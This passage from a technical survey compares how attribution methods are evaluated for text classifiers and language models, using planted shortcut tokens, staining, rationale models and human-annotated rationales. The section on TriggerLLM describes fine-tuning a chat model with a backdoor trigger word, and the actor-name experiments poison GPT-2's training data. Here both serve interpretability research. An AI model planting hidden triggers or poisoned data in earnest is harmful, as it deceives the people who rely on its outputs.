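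The published ranks suggest that the mean gradient gets the sign wrong more than the size. For BERT on IMDB, the single planted token ranked first in 41% of reviews, yet its mean rank was 132. Random ordering gave a mean rank of 120 for the LSTM, which implies about 240 tokens per review. If the planted token ranked first in 41% of reviews and last in the rest, its mean rank would be about 140. The reported 132 is close to that, so the token probably had one of the most extreme scores in nearly every review, but often with the wrong sign.

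BERT's design may explain this, though neither paper discusses it. Right after the embedding layer, BERT subtracts the mean of each token's vector from every entry in that vector. Adding the same amount to every entry beforehand therefore cannot change the output, so the entries of the gradient must sum to zero. For example, a gradient of (3, −1, −2) has a norm of 3.7 and a mean of 0. If the team took gradients before this subtraction, every token's mean gradient was zero apart from rounding error. That error would tend to be largest where the gradient is large, and it would have no consistent sign.

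Wrong signs may also explain some failures of gradient times input. On the IMDB LSTM with a context token, gradient times input had a mean rank of 212, against 161 for a random order. A method can do worse than random on this measure if it gives one planted token a strongly negative score, which puts that token at the bottom of the ranking. A norm avoids this problem because it can't be negative, but it also doesn't show which label a token supports.

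Anyone searching for shortcuts still has to choose how to reduce each token's attribution vector to a score. *DBR* (2025), a method for making classifiers rely less on shortcuts, identifies likely shortcut tokens by the L2 norm of their integrated-gradients vectors. The Google team tested integrated gradients only with a signed sum, so its results do not cover the L2 norm.

### What the checks prove

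High accuracy on the synthetic test set doesn't prove that only the planted tokens affect a network's output. Suppose the raw score for "positive" gets +10 or −10 from the shortcut and +2 or −2 from the review's wording. "The zeroa cast is onea wonderful" then scores −8, and the same text with "dreadful" scores −12. The network labels both correctly, but "wonderful" still changes the score, so an accurate attribution should give it some credit.

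Precision and mean rank allow other words to have some influence, because they require only that the planted tokens outrank them. The accuracy figures make it likely that they do, since a network in which one word could outweigh the shortcut would mislabel short reviews where the two conflict. Bastings and colleagues also built test sets in which the shortcut always contradicts the original label, so the network has to override the wording every time, and they found very similar attribution results.

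The evidence that the network uses both tokens of a two-token shortcut is weaker. Every text in the synthetic test set for tokens in context contains the context token, so a network that used only the other token would still classify every text correctly. So would a network that used only the first token of an ordered pair. The training texts with a lone token discourage such rules, but neither check measures whether the network learned to disregard a lone token. A test set of reviews with lone tokens would measure this.

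The LSTM's scores of about one half could therefore mean either that the gradient missed a token the network used or that the network relied mainly on one token. The first explanation is more likely for Toxicity with a context token, because LIME's precision there was 0.96 when it deleted words instead of replacing them.

Whether both planted tokens should get equal credit depends on the shortcut and on what the review is compared with. If the network learned the intended rule for an ordered pair, removing either token switches the shortcut off, so the two should get equal credit, as in an AND function. For a token in context, the credit depends on the comparison. If the review is compared with the same review without artificial tokens, both planted tokens are necessary. If it is compared with a review that has the same context token but the opposite label, only the other token differs, and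 that token should get all the credit. A method that makes the second comparison would score 0.5 without making an error.

The review's own wording complicates matters further. Suppose the network follows the ordered pair when both tokens are present, follows "wonderful" when the pair is incomplete, and gives a probability of ½ when it has neither the pair nor "wonderful". These are the exact Shapley values for the predicted label, with deletion as the baseline.

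| Text | Predicted label | "zeroa" | "onea" | "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the zeroa cast is onea wonderful | Negative | 5/12 | 5/12 | −1/3 |
| the onea cast is zeroa wonderful | Positive | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

In the second text, the shortcut and the wording indicate the same label. "Wonderful" usually settles the label before both planted tokens have been added, so it gets four times as much credit as either of them. An exact calculation would therefore have a precision of only ½, although the network would follow the planted tokens if they conflicted with the wording.

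This is probably a minor problem in the published results, because real reviews spread their sentiment over several words, each of which gets less credit than "wonderful" does here. The test sets in which the shortcut always contradicts the wording avoid the problem, and using them barely changed the scores.

### Changing the labels of existing words

The cue can also be ordinary words already in the text. In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) changed only the labels. They picked two words at random from the vocabulary, found all the training reviews that contained both, and gave them all the label that was less common in that group. They trained a classifier on the altered labels and kept it only if it followed the new rule, or stain, on at least 90% of reviews containing both words. The average was 95%.

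They then explained the classifiers' predictions on test reviews whose labels the stain had reversed, and measured recall, the share of the two words that appeared among a method's top one to five words. They used three sets of reviews (films, mobile phones and books), five kinds of classifier whose only input was which words occur in a text, and five random stains for each combination.

A greedy method that removes the words with the largest effect on the output generally did better than LIME and SHAP, except on decision trees. Sippy and colleagues found this surprising because the stain requires both words and the greedy method ignores interactions. But the result makes sense if the method removes each word on its own, because ablation assigns importance to both words in an AND rule like this one, though it would fail on an OR rule.

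When a stain depends on an ordinary word such as "battery", a classifier may again learn it from a stand-in such as "charger" if that word nearly always appears with "battery". Sippy and colleagues average scores over random stains so that stand-ins affect all methods alike, and they advise using the scores only to compare methods. Averaging doesn't help if the word the classifier relies on suits one method better than another.

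A method that hides words also needs a classifier that can handle texts without the cue. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), which reused staining on pairs of sentences, therefore hid the stain in about 10% of the training examples.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) made articles ("a", "an" and "the") the only source of information about a review's label. They gave each of 12,000 beer reviews a random label, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. A classifier that ignored the articles would get about 500 of the 1,000 test reviews right, but all of their classifiers exceeded 97% accuracy.

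Zhou and colleagues tested attention, which many people read as an attribution, on text where only the articles predict the label. Their network turns each word into a vector with an LSTM, then averages the vectors using attention weights that sum to one. They expected the articles to receive nearly all the attention. In the first network, the articles received 8.6%, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

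In two harder datasets, only half of each review was informative. In one, the articles in the first half matched the label, and those in the second half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. The other reversed the halves. The table compares the articles' share of the words with their average share of the attention over 11 training runs. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation in percentage points.

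| Where articles are informative | Informative articles: share of words | Share of attention | Other articles: share of words | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 7.9% | 10.3% ± 2.4 | None in the data | None in the data |
| First half | 4.1% | 15.9% ± 25.7 | 3.8% | 5.9% ± 4.0 |
| Second half | 3.8% | 12.0% ± 8.4 | 4.1% | 12.6% ± 9.3 |

Attention weights are clearly a poor guide to which words the network's prediction depends on, but they aren't necessarily arbitrary. The LSTM processes the whole review before the averaging step, so the vector for "cast" in "the cast" can carry information about "the", and the network may get that information by attending to "cast".

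Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those. Despite the name, no annotator marks the words. The team trained the models to select a set percentage of the words and measured precision (the share of selected words that were informative articles) and recall (the share of informative articles that the models selected).

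When every article was informative, targets from 7% to 15% of the words gave nearly the best possible results. Articles make up 7.9% of the words, so a model that selects 15% can't have a precision above about 53%. One of the two versions failed at the lowest target, tending to select the first few words of each review. It still reached over 97% accuracy, because even a few articles are enough to identify the label.

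On the half-informative reviews, the models selected almost only articles. The models, especially the version trained by reinforcement learning, often selected uninformative articles and missed informative ones. Zhou and colleagues regard selecting an uninformative article as worse than selecting an unrelated word, because a reader would conclude that the article affected the label.

Zhou and colleagues assign labels at random, which removes the doubt about "dragon" and "lizard" because no word other than the cue predicts the label. They also warn that a network can treat the absence of a cue as evidence, the same problem Faber and colleagues raised for graph motifs. Giving each class its own version of the cue reduces this risk. The Google design also mixes in ordinary reviews that have no planted tokens and can carry either label, so a missing token can't by itself indicate one class.

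In the first network trained on reviews with an informative first half, attention fell only on the informative articles. Ten more runs did not reproduce this, as the standard deviation of 25.7 points shows. Such variation matters for the Google results too, because every figure from Bastings and colleagues comes from a single trained network and a single run. Attention weights may vary more between runs than gradients do, and for BERT the gradient's norm leads on all six two-token datasets, usually by a wide margin. But a difference such as 0.71 against 0.77 on one dataset could easily disappear with another random seed.

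### From artificial tokens to ordinary words

Artificial tokens make a clean test but an unusually easy one, because ranking tokens by their rarity in ordinary English would put "zeroa" and "onea" first every time, without looking at the network. Running each attribution method on the network trained without the shortcut would be a useful control. If a method still ranked the planted tokens first, its success on the network trained with the shortcut would have little to do with what that network had learned.

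Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a weaker and more natural cue. They replaced actors' names in IMDB reviews so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 as a classifier. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews, compared with the 20% of extra data in the Google tests.

That was enough to affect the classifier. Putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. With names in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier predicted the name's label in every review where name and sentiment conflicted. A name that appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched its label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

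An attribution method should not always rank a cue this weak first. More than half of the positive reviews kept their correct label despite the "negative" actor, so other words must have outweighed the name. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore compared each method's score for the planted name with its score for a random name in the same review, which also controls for methods that favour names in general. LIME and their own method, which traces the output of selected attention heads back to tokens, separated the planted name from the random one better than integrated gradients did. They did not test the gradient's norm, so it is unclear whether its success with BERT extends to this case.

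Shortcuts that occur naturally in the data are even harder to score. In 100 film reviews containing a numerical rating, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that reversing the rating changed BERT's prediction in 34% of reviews and deleting it changed the prediction in 9%. A rating was among the top five tokens in 64% of reviews with the gradient and 78% with integrated gradients, when the mean was used to reduce each method's output to one score per token. Leaving the rating out of the top five may sometimes be correct, since the rating did not decide the label in most of these reviews.

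*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) accepts planted tokens as a valid test of the networks trained on them, but argues that the results depend on the model and task and so don't carry over to the unmodified datasets people care about. Bastings and colleagues at Google recommend the gradient's norm only for checking whether BERT classifiers of single texts have learned simple token patterns, and say the test needs repeating for shortcuts based on syntax or on overlap between two texts.

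Zhou and colleagues suggest a dry run, in which developers train the kind of model they use on data with a known cue and check whether their chosen attribution method finds it. This takes little compute for a small classifier, and a method that fails is a poor choice for finding a similar shortcut in the real model. Passing is weaker evidence, because the real shortcut may be subtler than the planted one or spread over more words.

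## Planted words in language models and in natural sentences

A classifier gives one label, so it is fairly clear what an attribution has to explain. A language model generates a reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Each generated token is therefore both an output to explain and a feature that can receive credit. The correct attribution depends on which tokens are allowed to receive credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words narrow down what can follow. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black".

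Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a model's answers to 120 general-knowledge questions. When all earlier tokens could receive credit, the model's own words received 29% of it and the question 25%. Someone investigating a false statement in a summary could conclude from a result like this that the source document didn't matter. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

Long prompts make attribution harder. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) report in *TracLLM* that Shapley-type methods are too slow or too inaccurate when the prompt contains whole documents, and they look for the responsible passages instead of tokens. The first tokens in a sequence often receive a large share of the credit regardless of what the text says, so *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) excludes them before comparing scores. Many tokens also legitimately matter. If a user asks for a French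 summary of a report, the instruction, the word "French" and much of the report all affect the reply, and nobody can specify the correct share for each.

### A trigger word in a chat model

Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by planting one word that overrides the rest of the prompt. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, to reply with a single Chinese word whenever the prompt contains "Bumfuzzle". The training data included ordinary prompts paired with the original model's replies, and the same prompts with the trigger added, paired with the fixed reply. The resulting model, TriggerLLM, should behave normally unless the prompt contains the trigger. They also trained a "deterministic" version more aggressively so that it would respond to the trigger more reliably.

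The table gives average scores over 1,000 prompts (100 for Shapley sampling, which is slow).

| Method | TriggerLLM | Deterministic version |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The published formula divides the trigger's attribution by the sum of the other tokens' positive attributions, but the software probably includes the trigger in that sum. Otherwise the score would have no upper limit, and ablation would be unlikely to score exactly 1.000 on every prompt. If the software does include it, the score is the trigger's share of the total positive attribution. For example, if the trigger gets 4 and three other tokens get 3, 1 and −2, the score is 4/8, or 0.5.

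A share like this falls as the prompt gets longer. If the trigger gets 10 and 200 other tokens get +0.1 or −0.1 in equal numbers, the score is again 0.5, although the trigger's attribution is a hundred times as large as any other. The trigger could rank first even with a score of 0.078. Lee and colleagues do not report its rank, so the low scores don't show that a reader would have missed the trigger.

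Most of the fall in scores from the deterministic version to TriggerLLM seems to come from the model rather than the attribution methods. Ablation gives the best clue, because it blanks one token at a time and records the model's output, which leaves little room for error. Its score of 0.078 means that blanking the other tokens one by one lowered the output by roughly twelve times as much in total as blanking the trigger, so TriggerLLM's output depended on the rest of the prompt.

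This is odd, because both versions appear to have given the fixed reply to 100% of the test prompts that contained the trigger. TriggerLLM may have assigned that reply a lower probability. A model can favour the same reply with a probability of 60% or 99.99%, and other words have more influence at 60%. Alternatively, "Bumfuzzle" may span several tokens, and TriggerLLM may still have recognised it with one missing. Ablation would then give each token little credit, as it does for OR, and the method would have caused part of the fall after all. Blanking the whole word at once would distinguish between these explanations.

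The deterministic version separates the methods more clearly, but its scores also need careful interpretation. Shapley sampling gives a token no credit if adding it never changes the output, so a score of 0.669 means that other words did change the output in some partly blanked prompts. This may happen before the trigger is added, when the fixed reply is extremely unlikely but other words still change its probability. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from one in a billion to one in a million counts as much as a rise from 0.1% to 100%. Ablation rarely produces such prompts, because it leaves the trigger intact in every run except those that blank part of it.

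That explanation does not apply to Kernel SHAP, which estimates the same Shapley values and scored 0.135. The likely cause is too few runs of the model, as on the Boolean formulas and the hand-built AND network.

The deterministic version is the only model in which the trigger clearly dominates, but it is also badly damaged. It answered only 8.0% of the school maths problems in GSM8K correctly, compared with 49.8% for the original model and 50.8% for TriggerLLM.

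### Distractor sentences in arithmetic problems

A one-word reply avoids the problem of credit passing through the model's own text. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, test longer outputs, where this problem does arise. They took 1,258 arithmetic problems of at least three sentences and inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the original sentences. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters reasoned through the problems in writing, and the attribution had to explain the final sentence, which contains the answer. The reference attribution gives equal credit to each original sentence and none to the inserted ones.

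Their method, CAGE, follows credit through the intermediate steps. Suppose the answer depends 70% on a sentence that the model wrote earlier and 30% on prompt sentence B, and the earlier sentence depends entirely on prompt sentence A. The usual procedure discards credit given to generated text, so B gets everything. CAGE passes the 70% back to A. With all the direct shares in a matrix $M$, the total influence over paths of every length is

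$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = M(I - M)^{-1}.$$

CAGE sets negative attributions to zero and rescales each row to sum to 1, so it cannot show that a sentence counted against the answer.

Walker and Ewetz score attributions by coverage, the fraction of original sentences whose credit is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. With three original sentences, a sentence counts as covered if it gets between 1/6 and 1/2 of the credit. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and underlying attribution method.

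The formula has a flaw that the paper doesn't discuss. If a method gives equal credit to three original sentences and three distractors, each original sentence gets 1/6, which is just inside the permitted range, so coverage is a perfect 1 although half the credit went to distractors. The best published average is 0.635. Equal credit gets a perfect score whenever the distractors do not outnumber the original sentences, and the two kinds alternate in the paper's worked example. A method can therefore gain coverage just by spreading its credit more evenly, which CAGE may well do when it combines many paths. The share of credit on distractors would have been a better measure.

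### Scores that delete tokens

Walker and Ewetz also use a test without a known answer. They delete prompt sentences from highest to lowest attribution and record how quickly the probability of the original output falls. CAGE did better in all 80 of these comparisons. The two tests rank the underlying methods very differently, as the results for Qwen3 8B without CAGE show.

| Method | Coverage (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
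|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.582 | 0.204 |
| Context length probing | 0.423 | 0.161 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.406 | 0.223 |
| ReAGent | 0.250 | 0.202 |
| Sentence ablation | 0.230 | 0.195 |

Sentence ablation comes last on coverage and second on deletion. It has an advantage on deletion because the method and the test both overwrite sentences with an end-of-text marker and measure the probability of the same output. Since coverage is also flawed, neither metric ranks the methods reliably.

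Many new methods for language models have only the second kind of evidence. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) replace the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measure the drop in the probability of the correct next token, then repeat the test keeping only the top-ranked tokens. Their method had the best combined score on all three datasets. The plain gradient did worse than a random order on two of them, though the gradient's norm was the best way to find planted tokens in BERT. The models and tasks differ too much for one result to refute the other, but a developer who knew only one result would choose the wrong method for the other setting.

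Other papers rely on weaker evidence. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, 2026) introduces a dataset for generated text and reports better faithfulness and closer agreement with human annotations. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of a reply with its average over all the tokens that could fill one position in the prompt, and examines the results for seven prompts and eight models.

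A deletion score shows whether removing the top-ranked tokens destroys the output, but not whether the model used those tokens when the prompt was intact. The objections to deletion tests on images and graphs apply here too. The damaged input may itself disrupt the model, and a fact stated twice can survive the deletion of either statement. Without a known answer, the best possible score is unknown, so nobody can say how good a score of 0.161 is.

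To test methods that trace a model's outputs to training documents, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tunes models on invented facts. Only the documents stating a fact can be its source, so the correct answer is known in advance. Placing an invented fact in one sentence of a long prompt would also give prompt attribution a known answer.

### Actors' names in film reviews

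"Bumfuzzle" is as conspicuous as the artificial tokens of the shortcut protocol. Eshuijs and colleagues instead planted the names of "positive" and "negative" actors in GPT-2's training data. Such names fit naturally in a film review and only make one verdict more likely. The team cut 24,862 training reviews to two sentences each, then gave the model about 10,000 test reviews in three versions, with the original name, the "positive" actor and the "negative" actor.

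To find where a name takes effect, they ran the model on a review containing the planted name and replaced the internal values of one component at a time with those from the same review with a neutral name. A few attention heads in the last layers mattered most. These heads attend to the name and use information that the first layer added to its tokens to push the output towards a label. Transferring only this circuit's values into reviews with neutral names reproduced 57% of the damage that the "negative" actor's name did to the model's predictions on positive reviews.

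Their attribution method, head-based token attribution (HTA), reads scores off such heads:

$$\text{HTA}_i = \sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{H}} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot \text{LD}\big(x_i^{l-1}W^{l,h}_{VO}\big).$$

The set $\mathcal{H}$ contains the heads with a large effect on the label. For head $h$ in layer $l$, $A$ is the attention weight from the last token to token $i$. The vector $x_i^{l-1}$ represents token $i$ as it enters the layer, $W_{VO}$ is the transformation the head applies to it, and LD converts the result into a difference between the two labels' raw scores. HTA requires one run of the model, while LIME requires a thousand or more.

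On 1,000 positive reviews, HTA and LIME were about equally likely to rate the "negative" actor above a random name. HTA's scores for the actor and for random names were further apart relative to their spread, which makes it easier for a user to choose a cut-off.

HTA had an advantage because the team designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes names in these same reviews. A second experiment supports HTA's choice of heads more independently. Switching those heads off raised accuracy by 18.5 percentage points on positive reviews with the "negative" actor and by 30.2 points on negative reviews with the "positive" actor. With the original names, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. It is not yet known whether other shortcuts pass through similar heads. The team also warns that a model that processes a sentence properly may combine the information for its prediction at the full stop, and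 HTA would then attribute the prediction to the full stop.

Planted names become a doubtful reference when they are rarer. With names in 0.1% of the training reviews instead of 0.3%, the "positive" actor lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 15 to 16 points in two of the four trained models, but by less than one point in the other two. The "negative" actor hardly affected those other two models either. If a model ignores a planted name, an attribution method is right to score it like any other name. This difference between models is lost when results are averaged over all four, so each model needs to be checked separately for whether it uses the planted names.

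### Sentences that differ only in gendered words

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) rewrite natural sentences instead of planting words in them. They collected 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. A classifier has to identify the version. In one dataset, only words that refer to the grammatical subject change, so "She touches the heart of her aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his aunt". In the other, every gendered word changes, so "aunt" also becomes "uncle". All the other words are supposed to occur equally often in each class, so the changed words serve as the ground truth.

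The team adapted BERT in several ways, from training only a new output layer to fine-tuning almost the whole network. With every gendered word changed, the adapted versions reached 98.7% to 99.8% accuracy. For comparison, the team also trained a small attention model from scratch.

The score is the share of credit that a method gives to the reference words. It doesn't penalize a method for missing one of two correct words, since a model may need only one of "she" and "her", so shares of 0.9 and 0 score 0.9. Integrated gradients did best on every version of BERT, and LIME and a gradient-based form of SHAP were also among the leaders. When only the subject's words changed, most methods scored below 0.25. Scores were higher on the other dataset, partly because more words count as correct there. On the sentence about the aunt, giving every word equal credit scores 2/7 if two words count as correct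 and 3/7 if three do.

No method beat a procedure that ignores the model and scores each word by its covariance with the label. This is expected when the reference describes the data. Wilming and colleagues state that they measure correctness against the data, and they treat the shortfall as a sign of bias in the model. For example, BERT may have learned from its training texts to associate "kitchen" with women, and an attribution that assigns importance to "kitchen" would reveal that association.

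Their evidence is that scores rose when they retrained or fine-tuned BERT's word embeddings. But when every gendered word changed, the version with almost everything fine-tuned scored lower than the versions with fixed attention layers. It was just as accurate and had more opportunity to unlearn old associations. Another explanation is that when the attention layers are fixed, training has to put the label information into the embeddings of "she" and "his" themselves, where attribution methods can easily find it.

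The accuracy figures also limit how much "kitchen" can affect the labels. A classifier that relied only on this word would give all three versions of a sentence the same label and get two of them wrong. The word could still shift the probabilities, and replacing it with a neutral one would show by how much. Without such a test, importance assigned to "kitchen" could reflect either a bias in the model or an error in the attribution method, and Wilming and colleagues concede that developers can't tell which.

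The list of reference words may be incomplete. "She touches" becomes "they touch" in the non-binary version, so the verb form also predicts the label. Yet in the sample record for "Paul loves his dog", only "Paul" and "his" count as correct. If the three-way task uses the same marking, a method that credits the verb loses points even though the verb meets the benchmark's own statistical criterion.

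## Human-annotated rationales as reference answers

Most readers of a film review can point to the words that show whether the writer liked the film. Researchers can use the words that annotators mark, called rationales, as reference answers for any classifier of ordinary text, but the choice of words depends on the annotator and the instructions.

### How people mark the evidence

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted to train classifiers from fewer labeled texts. Their guidelines asked annotators to highlight the main passages in positive film reviews that would persuade someone to see the film, and the words in negative reviews that would keep someone away. Annotators could skim plot summaries and did not have to highlight every relevant passage. One of the authors, who knew each review's label, annotated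 1,800 reviews and highlighted an average of 8.55 passages in each.

Four people marked a smaller set so that the team could measure agreement. The least thorough highlighted 5.0 passages per review and the most thorough 11.4. Of the least thorough annotator's passages, 91% overlapped with at least one other person's. But only 40% of the most thorough annotator's passages overlapped with the least thorough annotator's, even though any overlap counted. One annotator took "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence for a positive label, while another highlighted part of it to support a negative one. In a follow-up, *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) treated each annotator's choice of passages as partly random.

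Many later papers use beer reviews with a different kind of reference, in which each sentence is labeled by the aspect of the beer it covers. The reviews come from sites such as BeerAdvocate, where users rate a beer's look, smell, taste and feel, as *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012) describes. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reports that about 1,000 reviews are annotated this way. For a model that predicts the smell rating, the reference is every sentence about smell, including sentences that don't help predict the rating.

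*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) used these sentences to score a network that selects a few words and predicts the rating from them alone. The selected words fell inside the right sentences 96% of the time, compared with 81% for an attention model. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) gives the figures on the hardest of three aspects as 80% and 65%. The measure is precision, so a selector that picks one correct word and misses the rest of the sentence scores 100%.

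People disagree more about hate speech. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three crowd workers labeled each post hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify the label, on average about 5.5 of the 23 words per post. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the main annotation. Some workers highlighted posts they had not labeled themselves, so they were justifying another person's decision.

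Some of the human labels look wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier whose predictions differed from 597 of 1,922 test labels. Two researchers reviewed those 597 posts and found problems in 335, such as posts labeled "normal" that insulted a group. A faulty label makes the rationale faulty too, because the highlighted words justify the wrong conclusion. The true number could be higher, since the reviewers did not check posts where the prediction matched the label.

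### ERASER and its overlap scores

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts seven datasets with rationales into one format. Cohen's kappa, in the last column, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Task | Training / test examples | Tokens per text | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome? | 7,958 / 959 | 4,761 | Not measured |
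| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from Wikipedia | 6,363 / 2,817 | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative? | 1,600 / 200 | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Do the sources support or refute a claim? | 97,957 / 6,111 | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question true? | 24,029 / 4,848 | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers is right? | 8,733 / 1,092 | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither? | 549,309 / 9,807 | 16 | 0.74 |

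The agreement figures are probably somewhat inflated. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, each annotator was compared with a majority that included that annotator's own marks. The FEVER figure comes from 24 documents.

A rationale can justify a label without containing all the evidence for it. An attribution method then loses points for crediting good evidence that nobody marked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark some texts exhaustively. The original marks cover 7.5% of the text in the validation set of film reviews, compared with 19.1% in the 50 reviews that were marked exhaustively.

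Annotation instructions also affect the reference answers. In e-SNLI, when the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, annotators could highlight words only in the second. For example, if the sentences are "A man is eating" and "A man is eating with his brother", the annotator has to mark something like "with his brother", but a network must read both sentences to tell that the brother is new information. An attribution that credits the first sentence may therefore be accurate, but it will still score lower.

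ERASER has two main overlap scores. If a method selects a set of tokens $A$ and people marked the set $H$, token F1 combines precision and recall:

$$P = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A|}, \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If a method scores every token, one can rank the tokens by score, plot precision against recall at each step down the ranking, and take the area under the curve (AUPRC). A perfect ranking gets 1, while a random ranking of a long text gets roughly the share of tokens that annotators marked.

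DeYoung and colleagues state that overlap measures plausibility and does not establish that a model relied on the marked words, so they added two other scores to assess that reliance.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Both scores delete tokens and need no human marks. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ on text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that the attribution ranks highest. Then

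$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability from deleting the top tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall from keeping only those tokens, so lower is better. The number of tokens can be the average length of a human rationale in the dataset. ERASER's published tables instead average over deletions of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

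Suppose a classifier has learned to associate an actor called Doe with bad films, as GPT-2 did with the names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted. Given the text "a tedious and clumsy thriller with Doe", it assigns the negative label a probability of 0.98, mostly because of the name. An annotator marks "tedious" and "clumsy" as the rationale. Two attribution methods might then score as follows (the probabilities are invented).

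| Top two words | Token F1 | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tedious", "clumsy" | 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| "Doe", "clumsy" | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The first attribution matches the annotator perfectly but misses what the classifier relied on.

DeYoung and colleagues found a milder version of this conflict in trained networks. The table shows their results for a BERT model with an LSTM on top, on the five datasets with shorter texts.

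| Dataset | AUPRC: attention | Gradient | LIME | Random | Comprehensiveness: attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
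| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On the first three datasets, the methods rank in exactly opposite orders on the two scores. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME ranks first on both scores. LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness because LIME and that score are both computed by deleting words and recording the output.

Attention appears to do much better on the two datasets with long documents. Its AUPRC is 0.506 on Evidence Inference and 0.525 on BoolQ, compared with 0.014 and 0.074 for random scores. These high figures may be an artefact of how the area is calculated. If a method gives every token the same score, the precision-recall curve has only two points, and joining them with a straight line gives an area of $(1 + p)/2$, where $p$ is the share of marked tokens. With $p$ at 0.014 and 0.074, the area is 0.507 and 0.537, close to the published figures.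 Attention weights that are nearly all tied would have this effect. The film reviews and MultiRC, where the gaps are modest, therefore provide the best evidence that attention is plausible but unfaithful.

### Agreement with people and other properties

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) measured how well explanations agreed with human annotations, along with four other properties. They tested the gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, ablation, Shapley sampling and LIME on a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. The datasets were e-SNLI, Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews and a set of tweets labeled by sentiment. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they used five trained networks and five untrained ones with random weights.

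Agreement is the average precision of a method's ranking against the human marks, a measure similar to AUPRC. Faithfulness is measured by masking the top 10% of words, then the top 20% and so on, and taking the area under the curve of the network's performance, so a lower area is better. The third property is how well the attributions predict the network's confidence. The last two are whether similar activations inside the network go with similar attributions, with one comparing across networks and the other across texts.

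These are the results for BERT. "L2" and "mean" are two ways of reducing a token's vector to one number.

| Method | e-SNLI: agreement | Faithfulness | Film reviews: agreement | Faithfulness | Tweets: agreement | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.624 | 37.1 | 0.193 | 50.2 | 0.774 | 37.0 |
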